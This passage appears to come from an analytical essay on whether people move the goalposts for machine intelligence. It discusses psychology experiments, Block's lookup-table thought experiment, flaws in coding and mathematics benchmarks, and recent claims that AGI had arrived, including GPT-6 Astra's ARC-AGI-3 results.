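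People who knew more about AI rated it as less magical but more capable. If understanding AI made people discount what it can do, their capability ratings should have been lower. The finding is therefore evidence, though not decisive, against the simplest version of the explanation account. Tully and colleagues measured participants' knowledge of AI but did not change it, so people with high scores may differ in other ways. In Study 3, for instance, scores on the AI test were fairly strongly correlated with scores on a test of history, biology, geography and literature. The ratings of capability and magic also don't show what participants would have said about intelligence. A participant can agree that AI can compose a song and still deny that composing a song takes intelligence, which is what the AI effect describes.

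For someone deciding whether a transition is under way, judging how capable a system is matters more than judging how magical it seems, so an adviser who finds it very capable but unmagical misses little. People who know little about AI are more likely to underrate it, but this is because they never knew what it could do, rather than because they learned how it works. They aren't necessarily complacent, since in Study 5 they were also more afraid of what AI might do to humanity.

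In Study 7, one group considered tasks that seem to call for distinctively human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other considered matching tasks that seem to need fewer of those traits, such as checking an outlet's facts and sources. People who knew more about AI were less willing than others to give it the first kind of task, but more willing to give it the second. This reversal suggests that something besides explanation is involved.

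### Are people protecting human distinctiveness?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, both then at Stanford, became interested in this question when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts that they noticed people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what the machine still couldn't do. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. Humans pointed to language and reason when comparing themselves with animals, but they might point to something else when comparing themselves with a machine that handles language and logic.

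Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all:

1. They drew up a list of 20 attributes and asked about 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each. People rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.
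2. About 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. The trees served as a control, since any article about an impressive nonhuman thing might make people think about what humans are like.
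3. The third study examined whether the effect came from thinking of a nonhuman thing in human terms, and not from AI in particular.
4. The fourth examined whether participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.
5. In the fifth, a mere mention of advances in AI was enough to raise the ratings.

Monin told Simmons that the increase appeared every time they mentioned advances in AI, so neither alternative seems to explain it away.

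Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with AI. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that participants did not regard these attributes as any less essential to being human. This fits poorly with Tesler's explanation. If people protected their uniqueness by disowning whatever machines can do, participants should have downgraded logic and computation first. Instead, they gave more weight to love, humour and belief.

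Hofstadter came to think less of chess, and he ranked music and literature above it. Santoro and Monin found something like the second change in ordinary people, but not the first, which is the one that corresponds to the AI effect. Confusingly, they also called their own finding the AI effect. They measured how essential people consider a trait to being human, not whether news of AI's progress changes how capable or intelligent people think machines are. Most of the distinctive attributes aren't intellectual abilities, so a person can believe without contradiction that love matters more to being human than they once thought and that machines are more intelligent than they used to be.

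Someone could also consistently keep logic on the list of human essentials while insisting that a machine only imitates it. Monin says that with each new advance he heard people call it "not real intelligence" but mimicry and pattern matching. This is the AI effect proper, but it was one of the observations that prompted the research, not a finding.

Participants read about these advances in the months before ChatGPT's release, when it was easier to say that no machine had a personality or a sense of humour. SPSP's article asks whether people who now use language models routinely still feel threatened or will get used to sharing traits with machines. Repeating the second study would help answer this. If people now credit AI with a sense of humour, and news about AI no longer makes them rate humour as more essential, they are still shifting their emphasis to whatever machines lack. If they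 also rate humour as less essential than before, they are discounting an ability after a machine acquires it, which the original participants did not do.

Exposure to humanlike machines can also make people see other people as less human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports this effect in five studies of humanlike robots and software. Participants saw the machines as less than fully human, and their view of people moved towards that level, which led to various forms of mistreatment. The effect was weaker when a machine had only high cognitive ability, and there was a contrast effect when its capabilities were incompatible with being human. News about AI may therefore make people defend human distinctiveness or lose some of their sense of it, depending partly on what kind of machine they have in mind.

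### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake, known as the ELIZA effect, of crediting simple programs with understanding they don't have. It is named after ELIZA, a program written in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA would ask whether he had. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how strongly people responded, and he later wrote that very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Hofstadter also warned about the effect, giving the trivial example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

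According to Weizenbaum, users responded as if the program were interested in them even when they knew it was not. This is limited evidence against the idea that explanation dispels the impression of intelligence, because knowing that something is a program is different from knowing the rules it follows. Some of his users may also have been playing along. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed in 1984 that some people tried to trip the program up, but many more avoided questions likely to confuse it because, she thought, they wanted to keep the illusion going. People can also confide in a machine and later tell a colleague that it understands nothing. Weizenbaum was describing how people behave with a machine, while the AI effect is mostly about what they say when asked for a considered opinion.

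The argument about late recognition depends on people underrating machines, but if both tendencies are real, people will sometimes overrate them. A friendly chatbot may get too much credit, while a system that writes software overnight and never makes small talk may get too little, though it could matter far more to the economy. Recent experiments give some support to this worry. Researchers described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more to make people credit it with a mind, including the capacity for thought, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. People can evidently be wary of a machine without thinking it has much of a mind, so the public might still take a system seriously as a danger even if they gave it little credit for intelligence.

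### Has anyone measured the discounting directly?

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have asked people how much intelligence a task takes, told some of them that a machine can now do it, and checked whether their answer falls. That would directly test whether people discount an ability once a machine has it. Tully and colleagues did not ask about intelligence, and Santoro and Monin asked about human nature instead.

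In a series of experiments, people persistently judged artworks less favourably when a label attributed them to AI. Those who liked AI showed less of this bias, so attitudes to the maker evidently affect judgements of the work. But people also gave higher ratings to works they thought had taken more effort. Someone might therefore value a picture less because a machine made it in a few seconds, without doubting the machine's skill. A low rating for one picture also doesn't show that someone has decided painting never needed intelligence.

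An experiment could separate the two causes by showing all participants the same impressive result, such as a proof or a translation, and telling half that a person produced it and half that a machine did. Some in each half would also read a step-by-step account of the method. If explaining a result makes it seem less intelligent, the account should lower ratings of the person as well as the machine. If people are protecting the idea that humans are distinctive, they should rate the machine lower even without the account, especially on tasks they had earlier called distinctively human. If both are true, the machine's rating should start lower and fall further after the explanation.

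The experiment should also ask a practical question, such as whether participants would prepare for the machine to take over that kind of work. Someone might say that translation needs no intelligence after all, but still advise a nephew against training as a translator. That person has discounted the ability but still recognised that the machine changes the prospects for human translators.

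## When is it right to change the criteria?

Someone who thinks less of translation once a machine can do it may be protecting human pride, but may also have learned something about translation. That second possibility is the main objection to premise 2, which holds that nothing people have learned justifies changing their criterion. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) contrasts the charge of moving the goalposts with this view, on which new tests simply reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

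The objection is plausible because nearly every criterion in this debate is a proxy test, a task used as evidence of a wider ability but not the same thing as that ability. Chess interested AI researchers because people seem to need foresight and judgement to play it well. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other mental work, but a pocket calculator that can multiply them is not. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which appeared soon after o3's high score on the ARC puzzles, makes a similar point about human intelligence tests, which are meant to predict how humans will perform in human domains.

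When a machine passes a test, either it has the wider ability the test was meant to measure or the task didn't require that ability. Before Deep Blue, nobody could be sure that searching through millions of positions would be enough to beat a world champion. Deep Blue won that way, and so people learned something new about what chess requires.

### Block's lookup-table machine

How far apart can performance and intelligence come? The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described the extreme case. He was attacking the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone says to it. This is the Turing test without the judges, whom Block distrusted because they might reject a thinking machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one such as ELIZA. His machine works like this:

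1. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite too.
2. A very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence.
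4. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine never gives a foolish answer, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

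Block considers the complaint that he is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. In his reply, a man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. People who stop admiring him when they find out haven't changed their idea of intelligence, which always allowed that a performance could mislead. In the same way, a critic who looks inside a machine and then thinks less of it may be applying an old criterion consistently.

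Block thinks something can be intelligent even if it works differently from a brain. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". He excludes one kind of processing, which he thinks lacks the necessary "richness", and he admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He therefore leaves open every case between the lookup table and the Martians, including all the machines people argue about.

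Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a good enough test of behaviour would make it unnecessary to examine a machine's internal processing. That would still not show that any particular test a machine had passed was good enough.

A more practical objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block starts with an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. There would then be 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

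That is a fair answer about a definition, but the size of the table is still evidence in favour of a real machine that passes. Nobody could build a table that large, so a computer that converses well for an hour on any subject must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Block suggests that a smaller store of answers combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, which is harder to rule out. Stored answers are much more worrying in a short test with published questions, because the whole table would fit on a memory stick.

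### Why "it is only computation" proves nothing by itself

Block's argument depends on which computation a machine performs. The reaction that Brooks complained about, "that's just a computation", is true of every program, including the lookup table, Deep Blue and, if one is possible, an intelligent program. It therefore can't be used to tell intelligent programs from others.

Searle argued that no computation could ever amount to thought. This position is consistent and doesn't involve changing the criteria, but it makes every test of a computer's intelligence pointless, so anyone who holds it should say so before proposing a test.

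More specific remarks, such as "it only searches" or "it only predicts the next word", are informative, because many programs do neither. But the critic still has to show that the method can pass the test without the wider ability. This is fairly easy for Deep Blue, because its builders could explain what it searched and how it scored positions. For a language model, predicting the next word is the task its developers first trained it on, and the phrase doesn't specify what the model had to learn to do that task well.

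A related claim is that a machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers. Block accepts this for his lookup table but not for machines in general. He thinks that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it.

### How much should one success count?

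It helps to put numbers on this, though the ones here are invented. Suppose a machine either has broad ability or relies on some narrow method, and an observer starts with odds of 1:99 in favour of broad ability, which is a probability of 1 per cent. When the machine passes a test, Bayes's rule says how to update:

odds after the pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with broad ability ÷ chance of a pass with a narrow method)

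The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the observer thinks a pass is 20 times likelier with broad ability, the odds rise to 20:99, or about 17 per cent. Then somebody discovers a shortcut, a narrow method that passes half as often as broad ability would. The ratio falls to 2 and the odds to 2:99, or about 2 per cent. The observer is right to give the same pass much less weight, because a system without broad ability is now more likely to pass.

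"It is only computation" is equally true under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should leave the odds as they were after the system passed the test. It is a mistake to use it to set the likelihood ratio of the pass itself to 1, because that assumes a narrow method would have been just as likely to pass.

After one test, this mistake hardly matters. After ten, it matters a great deal.

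| What the observer assumes about ten passes | Combined ratio | Final odds | Probability of broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a ratio of 2, and they are independent | 1,024 | 1024:99 | 91% |
| As above, but with a 1% chance of a shortcut common to all ten | At most 100 | At most 100:99 | At most about 50% |
| As above, but with a 10% chance of a common shortcut | At most 10 | At most 10:99 | At most about 9% |
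| Each has a ratio of 1 | 1 | 1:99 | 1% |

An observer who resets every likelihood ratio to 1 can dismiss each success with a decent excuse and never move from 1 per cent. Each excuse may be nearly right, because a ratio of 2 is weak evidence, and ignoring it on the first test leaves the observer's estimate only one percentage point too low. This is the most plausible way for premise 2 to be true of reasonable people.

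The middle rows give the sceptic's side. Independence here means that passing one test doesn't make a narrow machine likelier to pass the next. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one shortcut, such as having seen all the answers, would let a narrow machine pass all ten tests. Its chance of a perfect record is then at least 10 per cent. A broadly able machine's chance can't exceed 100 per cent, so it is at most ten times as high, and the 91 per cent falls to 9. An eleventh test open to the same shortcut would add almost nothing, but one where the shortcut doesn't help, with a ratio of 20, would raise the 9 per cent to about 67. Sceptics therefore do better to ask what the tests have in common than to find a separate excuse for each.

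A test can keep AI systems from relying on stored answers by asking questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that 17 of the problems now have solutions, including those found by people, and that every model it had tested by late October 2026 had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the solutions. Once developers train later models on those proofs, solving the same 17 problems will be weaker evidence of ability. Observers would then be right to give those solutions less weight, even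 though the test had not changed.

### Faults in coding and mathematics tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI found serious faults in three of the best-known tests of AI ability. Recognising these faults doesn't depend on any particular theory of intelligence.

| Test | Number of problems | Date | Problems found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | February 2026 | 59.4% of the 138 audited, or about 82 |
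| SWE-bench Pro, public part (coding) | 731 | July 2026 | 200 (27.4%) in an AI-assisted review, 249 (34.1%) according to software engineers |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 350 | June 2026 | 147 (42%), of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from 12 public Python projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from an earlier version, with experts checking each problem to remove bad ones. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. These were the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4 per cent found faulty doesn't apply to the whole set.

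Two kinds of fault account for most of the total. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the hidden tests required some detail of the solution that the description never mentioned, such as a function name. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description had left out. Both faults cause correct work to fail. If nobody could legitimately pass the 82 or so faulty problems, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. The apparent slowdown in progress may have been partly due to this limit on scores.

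OpenAI also found the opposite kind of error. It had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini recited the description and the fix when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, it recalled, apparently from the project's release notes, an option that the hidden tests required but the description didn't explicitly specify.

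This is Block's lookup table on a small scale, though a model that recited some answers didn't necessarily recite most of them. OpenAI concludes that gains on the test no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. Its evidence more clearly supports the weaker conclusion that the scores reflect both ability and exposure to the answers, in unknown proportions. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of tests on which it competes, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the test "Flawed".

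OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the new test had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's problems are broken, and again the errors can raise scores as well as lower them. A model that passed only the sound problems could score at most about 73 per cent by the AI-assisted count, or 66 per cent by the engineers' count. Since models reached 80.3 per cent, they must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason may be that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes, a fault that engineers found in 9.4 per cent of all the problems.

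Twice in five months, OpenAI rejected a test on which machines were doing well. It changed only the proxy. The criterion was still whether models can do real software work, so neither rejection made it harder for a machine to count as a good programmer.

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished maths problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised updated scores after a full human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42 per cent. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on that tier.

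On the corrected version of that tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An uncorrected test could have hidden an ability that good. So the correction probably helped the machines, which is the reverse of what the AI effect would lead people to do. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own models' scores deserve some caution, but Fable 5 belongs to a competitor.)

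All three revisions came after models had begun to score well. Criticism of a test is likely to increase just as machines start to pass it, even if everyone involved is honest, because its faults become easier to find. A wrong answer key is hard to notice while models fail nearly everything, but it becomes obvious when a strong model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer and someone checks. OpenAI adds that better models have made it much easier to inspect tests for faults.

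### Telling a warranted revision from an excuse

Some revision is unavoidable. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that AI testing often assumes "stability", the idea that a fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence. If no such set exists, people will have to replace their tests from time to time, and they will need a way to recognise bad reasons for doing so.

Scientists seldom give up a theory at the first observation that contradicts it, and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge the changes they make to protect it. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate the contrary observations. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to fit the observed motions, but these predicted nothing new. When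 Uranus later strayed from the path that Newton's theory required, astronomers made a progressive change: they proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune there. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AI progress, applies Lakatos's distinction to changes in the criteria for intelligence.

Three questions put this into practice:

- Did anyone name the flaw before the machine passed? If so, the critic can't have invented it to explain the result away. If not, the revision may still be sound, as the faulty answer keys in FrontierMath show.
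- Would people meet the new criterion? Block raises this when a critic proposes a Turing test of unlimited length. Few people could pass one that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred, so such a test would be a strange measure of intelligence.
- Does the revision predict failures that somebody then finds? This matters most, because a revision that makes such a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

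A recent mathematics test is a good example of the last. By May 2026, models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes a new test, SOOHAK, which includes 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. A model gets credit only for identifying the flaw, and no model tested did so for half of them. More computation made the models better at solving problems but did not similarly improve their ability to reject flawed ones. This criterion was introduced after the models' success, but mathematicians had already met it, since the flaws were found during quality control. It also revealed a weakness that earlier scores had not shown, at least in the models of the time.

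*Summits and Goalposts* regards the successive ARC tests as progressive for the same reason, because each one specifies in advance what a machine should be able to do. Models scored under 1 per cent on the third version when it came out in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize had reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. The predicted failures were real, but anyone who took them for a lasting limit was proved wrong within about six months.

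The proposal in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* is harder to judge. It would place AI systems in a series of different worlds, such as the body of a Mars robot or a strategy game against people, and rate their intelligence by how many goals they achieve efficiently and in how many worlds. The complaint behind it, that existing tests measure skills rather than intelligence, goes back at least to Chollet in 2019, so nobody invented it to deny o3 credit. But the designers can make the worlds harder as the systems improve, so the test would help rank systems without showing whether any of them had crossed a particular threshold.

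Failures are also easy to find if the critic may choose the tasks afterwards. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines generality as performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within stated limits on resources, and argues that a very small change in the distribution can remove it. A simpler case is a machine that succeeds at 90 per cent of office tasks and 20 per cent of household tasks. Its average is 83 per cent if a tenth of the tasks are household ones, and 55 per cent if half are. A company can raise the average by leaving out household tasks, and a critic can lower it by adding more, without either saying anything false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes that a definition of AGI should fail if a system can satisfy it on a narrow set of tasks that the claimant selects. The same rule could reasonably apply to critics.

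Judged by the three questions, the people who came to think less of chess were mostly justified. McCarthy was complaining about brute force eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The view that champion chess doesn't require general intelligence also implied that Deep Blue would be helpless outside its search, and Davis's question about the bishop confirmed that prediction. McCarthy's claim that programs would struggle on a board 32 squares wide could also be tested. So premise 2 is false for the downgrading of chess. Hofstadter was entitled to think that chess needed less thought than he had supposed, but his next criterion, writing music or literature at an artistic level, is more doubtful. Very few people can do that, so a machine's inability to do it would be weak evidence that it doesn't think.

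The Turing test is a less clear case. Block and other critics had identified its main flaw, that judges are gullible, long before any machine passed. A stricter version with expert judges and an hour of questioning would also be fair, provided the experts could reliably recognise real people, which the lay judges in Jones and Bergen's study often couldn't. But nobody has shown that a machine can pass using a shortcut comparable to Deep Blue's search. ELIZA's tricks, the obvious candidate, usually failed. A pass should therefore count as some evidence of intelligence, though weaker evidence than Turing thought.

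Whether Jones and Bergen's result should count for much less depends on whether experts with more time would identify the machine, which Jones and Bergen did not test. If experts did identify it, the critics' prediction would be confirmed and they would have good reason to change the criteria. Anyone who asked for ten hours and a panel of psychologists after the experts had failed would only be protecting their view from the evidence.

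## What happens when someone declares that AGI has arrived?

Since 2023 several prominent people have declared that a machine has become generally intelligent. If the AI effect had no exceptions, nobody would ever do this, because every success would raise the standard. So people can evidently loosen a criterion as well as tighten it. These declarations also help to test premise 3, that the people who would have to react to a transition judge by whether the system counts as intelligent. Because a declaration changes the label but not the machine, any reaction to it must be a reaction to the label.

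### Two declarations in 2023

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The team gave the model unusual tasks that were unlikely to be in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams, or proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They defined AGI as broad abilities in reasoning, planning and learning at or above human level, though they also reported that the model planned badly.

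Critics such as Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often writes about the limits of AI, mostly objected to the label and the method rather than to the reported answers. Outsiders could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell how new the tasks were to the model. The Microsoft team itself had called its approach informal. The critics accepted that the model had passed, but thought it was too likely to have used a shortcut for the passes to count for much.

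Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further in an essay that October, claiming that AGI was already here. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and expected that people would take decades to recognise AGI in a similar way. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, summarises their evidence as the ability of language models to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

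Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that a system's generality is separate from how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. He thinks predicting the next word is special, despite looking like a narrow task, because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that has mastered language can attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Language is a more separate faculty in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

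Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, doesn't dispute this breadth. He wants a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better, whereas today's models were trained on most of the internet. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by how many things it can do, while Bach, much like Chollet, judges it by how efficiently it learns. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, without either of them having changed his definition.

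The meaning of AGI has drifted, however. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now use the term mean what he would call superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious. If so, the standard for AGI has risen since researchers adopted the term, which would be a case of the AI effect. But this is his impression, and because he announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, he has a reason to think that everyone else's standard is too high.

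### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

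AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. This is odd in Brockman's case, because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI. He could have argued that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and people could have checked. Instead he gave a personal opinion and a forecast of what others would say later. Nobody can refute that forecast yet, and even if it came true, it would show only that people had come to use the word as he did.

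Musser writes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. His account of the researchers is a little too simple, given how few critics of chess and Go programs changed their criteria. His claim about the companies is easier to support, because their announcements are on record.

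Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of AGI research, tried Astra and told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His assessment is a fair reason to withhold the label if AGI requires creativity, but it is a poor guide to whether the system will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, which depends on its effects. Early steam pumps had large effects even though enough men with buckets could have done the same work.

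### One model, two scores

The best independent evidence about Astra came from ARC Prize, which refused to call it AGI. ARC Prize's third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions a player uses, so a machine that wins by trying everything scores badly.

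According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, with these scores and total costs:

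| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

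The effort setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Most likely, Astra could work out the games with either harness, but often lost track of what it had worked out when it had to rely on its own notes. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because Astra did not have to keep repeating its reasoning.

Live Science reports that many researchers objected to the higher score because rival developers can't use the adapter's features. They are right if the goal is to compare companies' models, which is what the Standard harness is for. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted on the day of the launch that Claude Fable 5, the model he saw as Astra's main competitor, did not yet have a published result.

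The adapter is easier to defend if the question is whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a test that erases the machine's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human player had. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone, and it can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. Neither score is a mistake, and anyone who quotes only one of them, whether 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI or 62.7 per cent as proof of its absence, leaves out half the result.

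Fortune found that a draft announcement sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6 per cent, while the public page gave 99.9. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed such changes in OpenAI's figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes until the best score appears. But both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, 98.6 for maximum effort and 99.9 for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better of two genuine scores, which still favours the model slightly. The changes to the model's reported rate of false answers are harder to explain. Live Science says that OpenAI changed it after the launch from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back.

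ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement, calling it a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize also reported that Astra's results contradicted its prediction that machines would keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

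ARC Prize still withheld the label, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so mastering them doesn't show that a system could learn a trade. ARC Prize didn't invent this reservation afterwards. When it launched the test, it said that saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to measure progress, would not prove AGI. It does have some interest in withholding the label, since an organisation that makes tests for AGI would have less work once AGI arrived.

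ARC Prize's next criterion deserves more suspicion. The organisation is considering tests of "open-ended innovation" and of whether systems can improve themselves. Both are worth measuring, especially for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but most people have never produced an important innovation. If the new test requires more than ordinary people can do, it will no longer measure the gap between machines and people that the series was meant to track.

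### How does Astra do on other proposed tests?

The AGI Society, which has a journal and a conference on the subject, tried to judge Brockman's and Huang's claims by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. The candidates include Turing's imitation game, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, completing a university degree, and holding down ordinary jobs. Several require a body, which Astra doesn't have.

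For some of the others, the evidence comes from systems other than Astra. Under the imitation game, the AGI Society could list only results from earlier GPT models. It makes the same point about mathematics. A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Combining the best results of several systems shows what a company can do, but no single machine has all of those abilities.

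OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether an AI agent can complete multistep business tasks across several programs. In independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's general index, and it fell in the rankings on a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. A model can improve greatly at mathematics and puzzles without improving at office work, so these results may be compatible with OpenAI's, although Live Science says they contradict them.

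The Charter's definition concerns office work, so AutomationBench and the test of 44 occupations bear on Brockman's claim more directly than the ARC games do. Neither supports the claim very well, but they don't settle the question either. A score of 41.4 per cent means little until somebody reports what experienced office workers score under the same conditions, and ranking machines against each other doesn't show how any of them compares with people.

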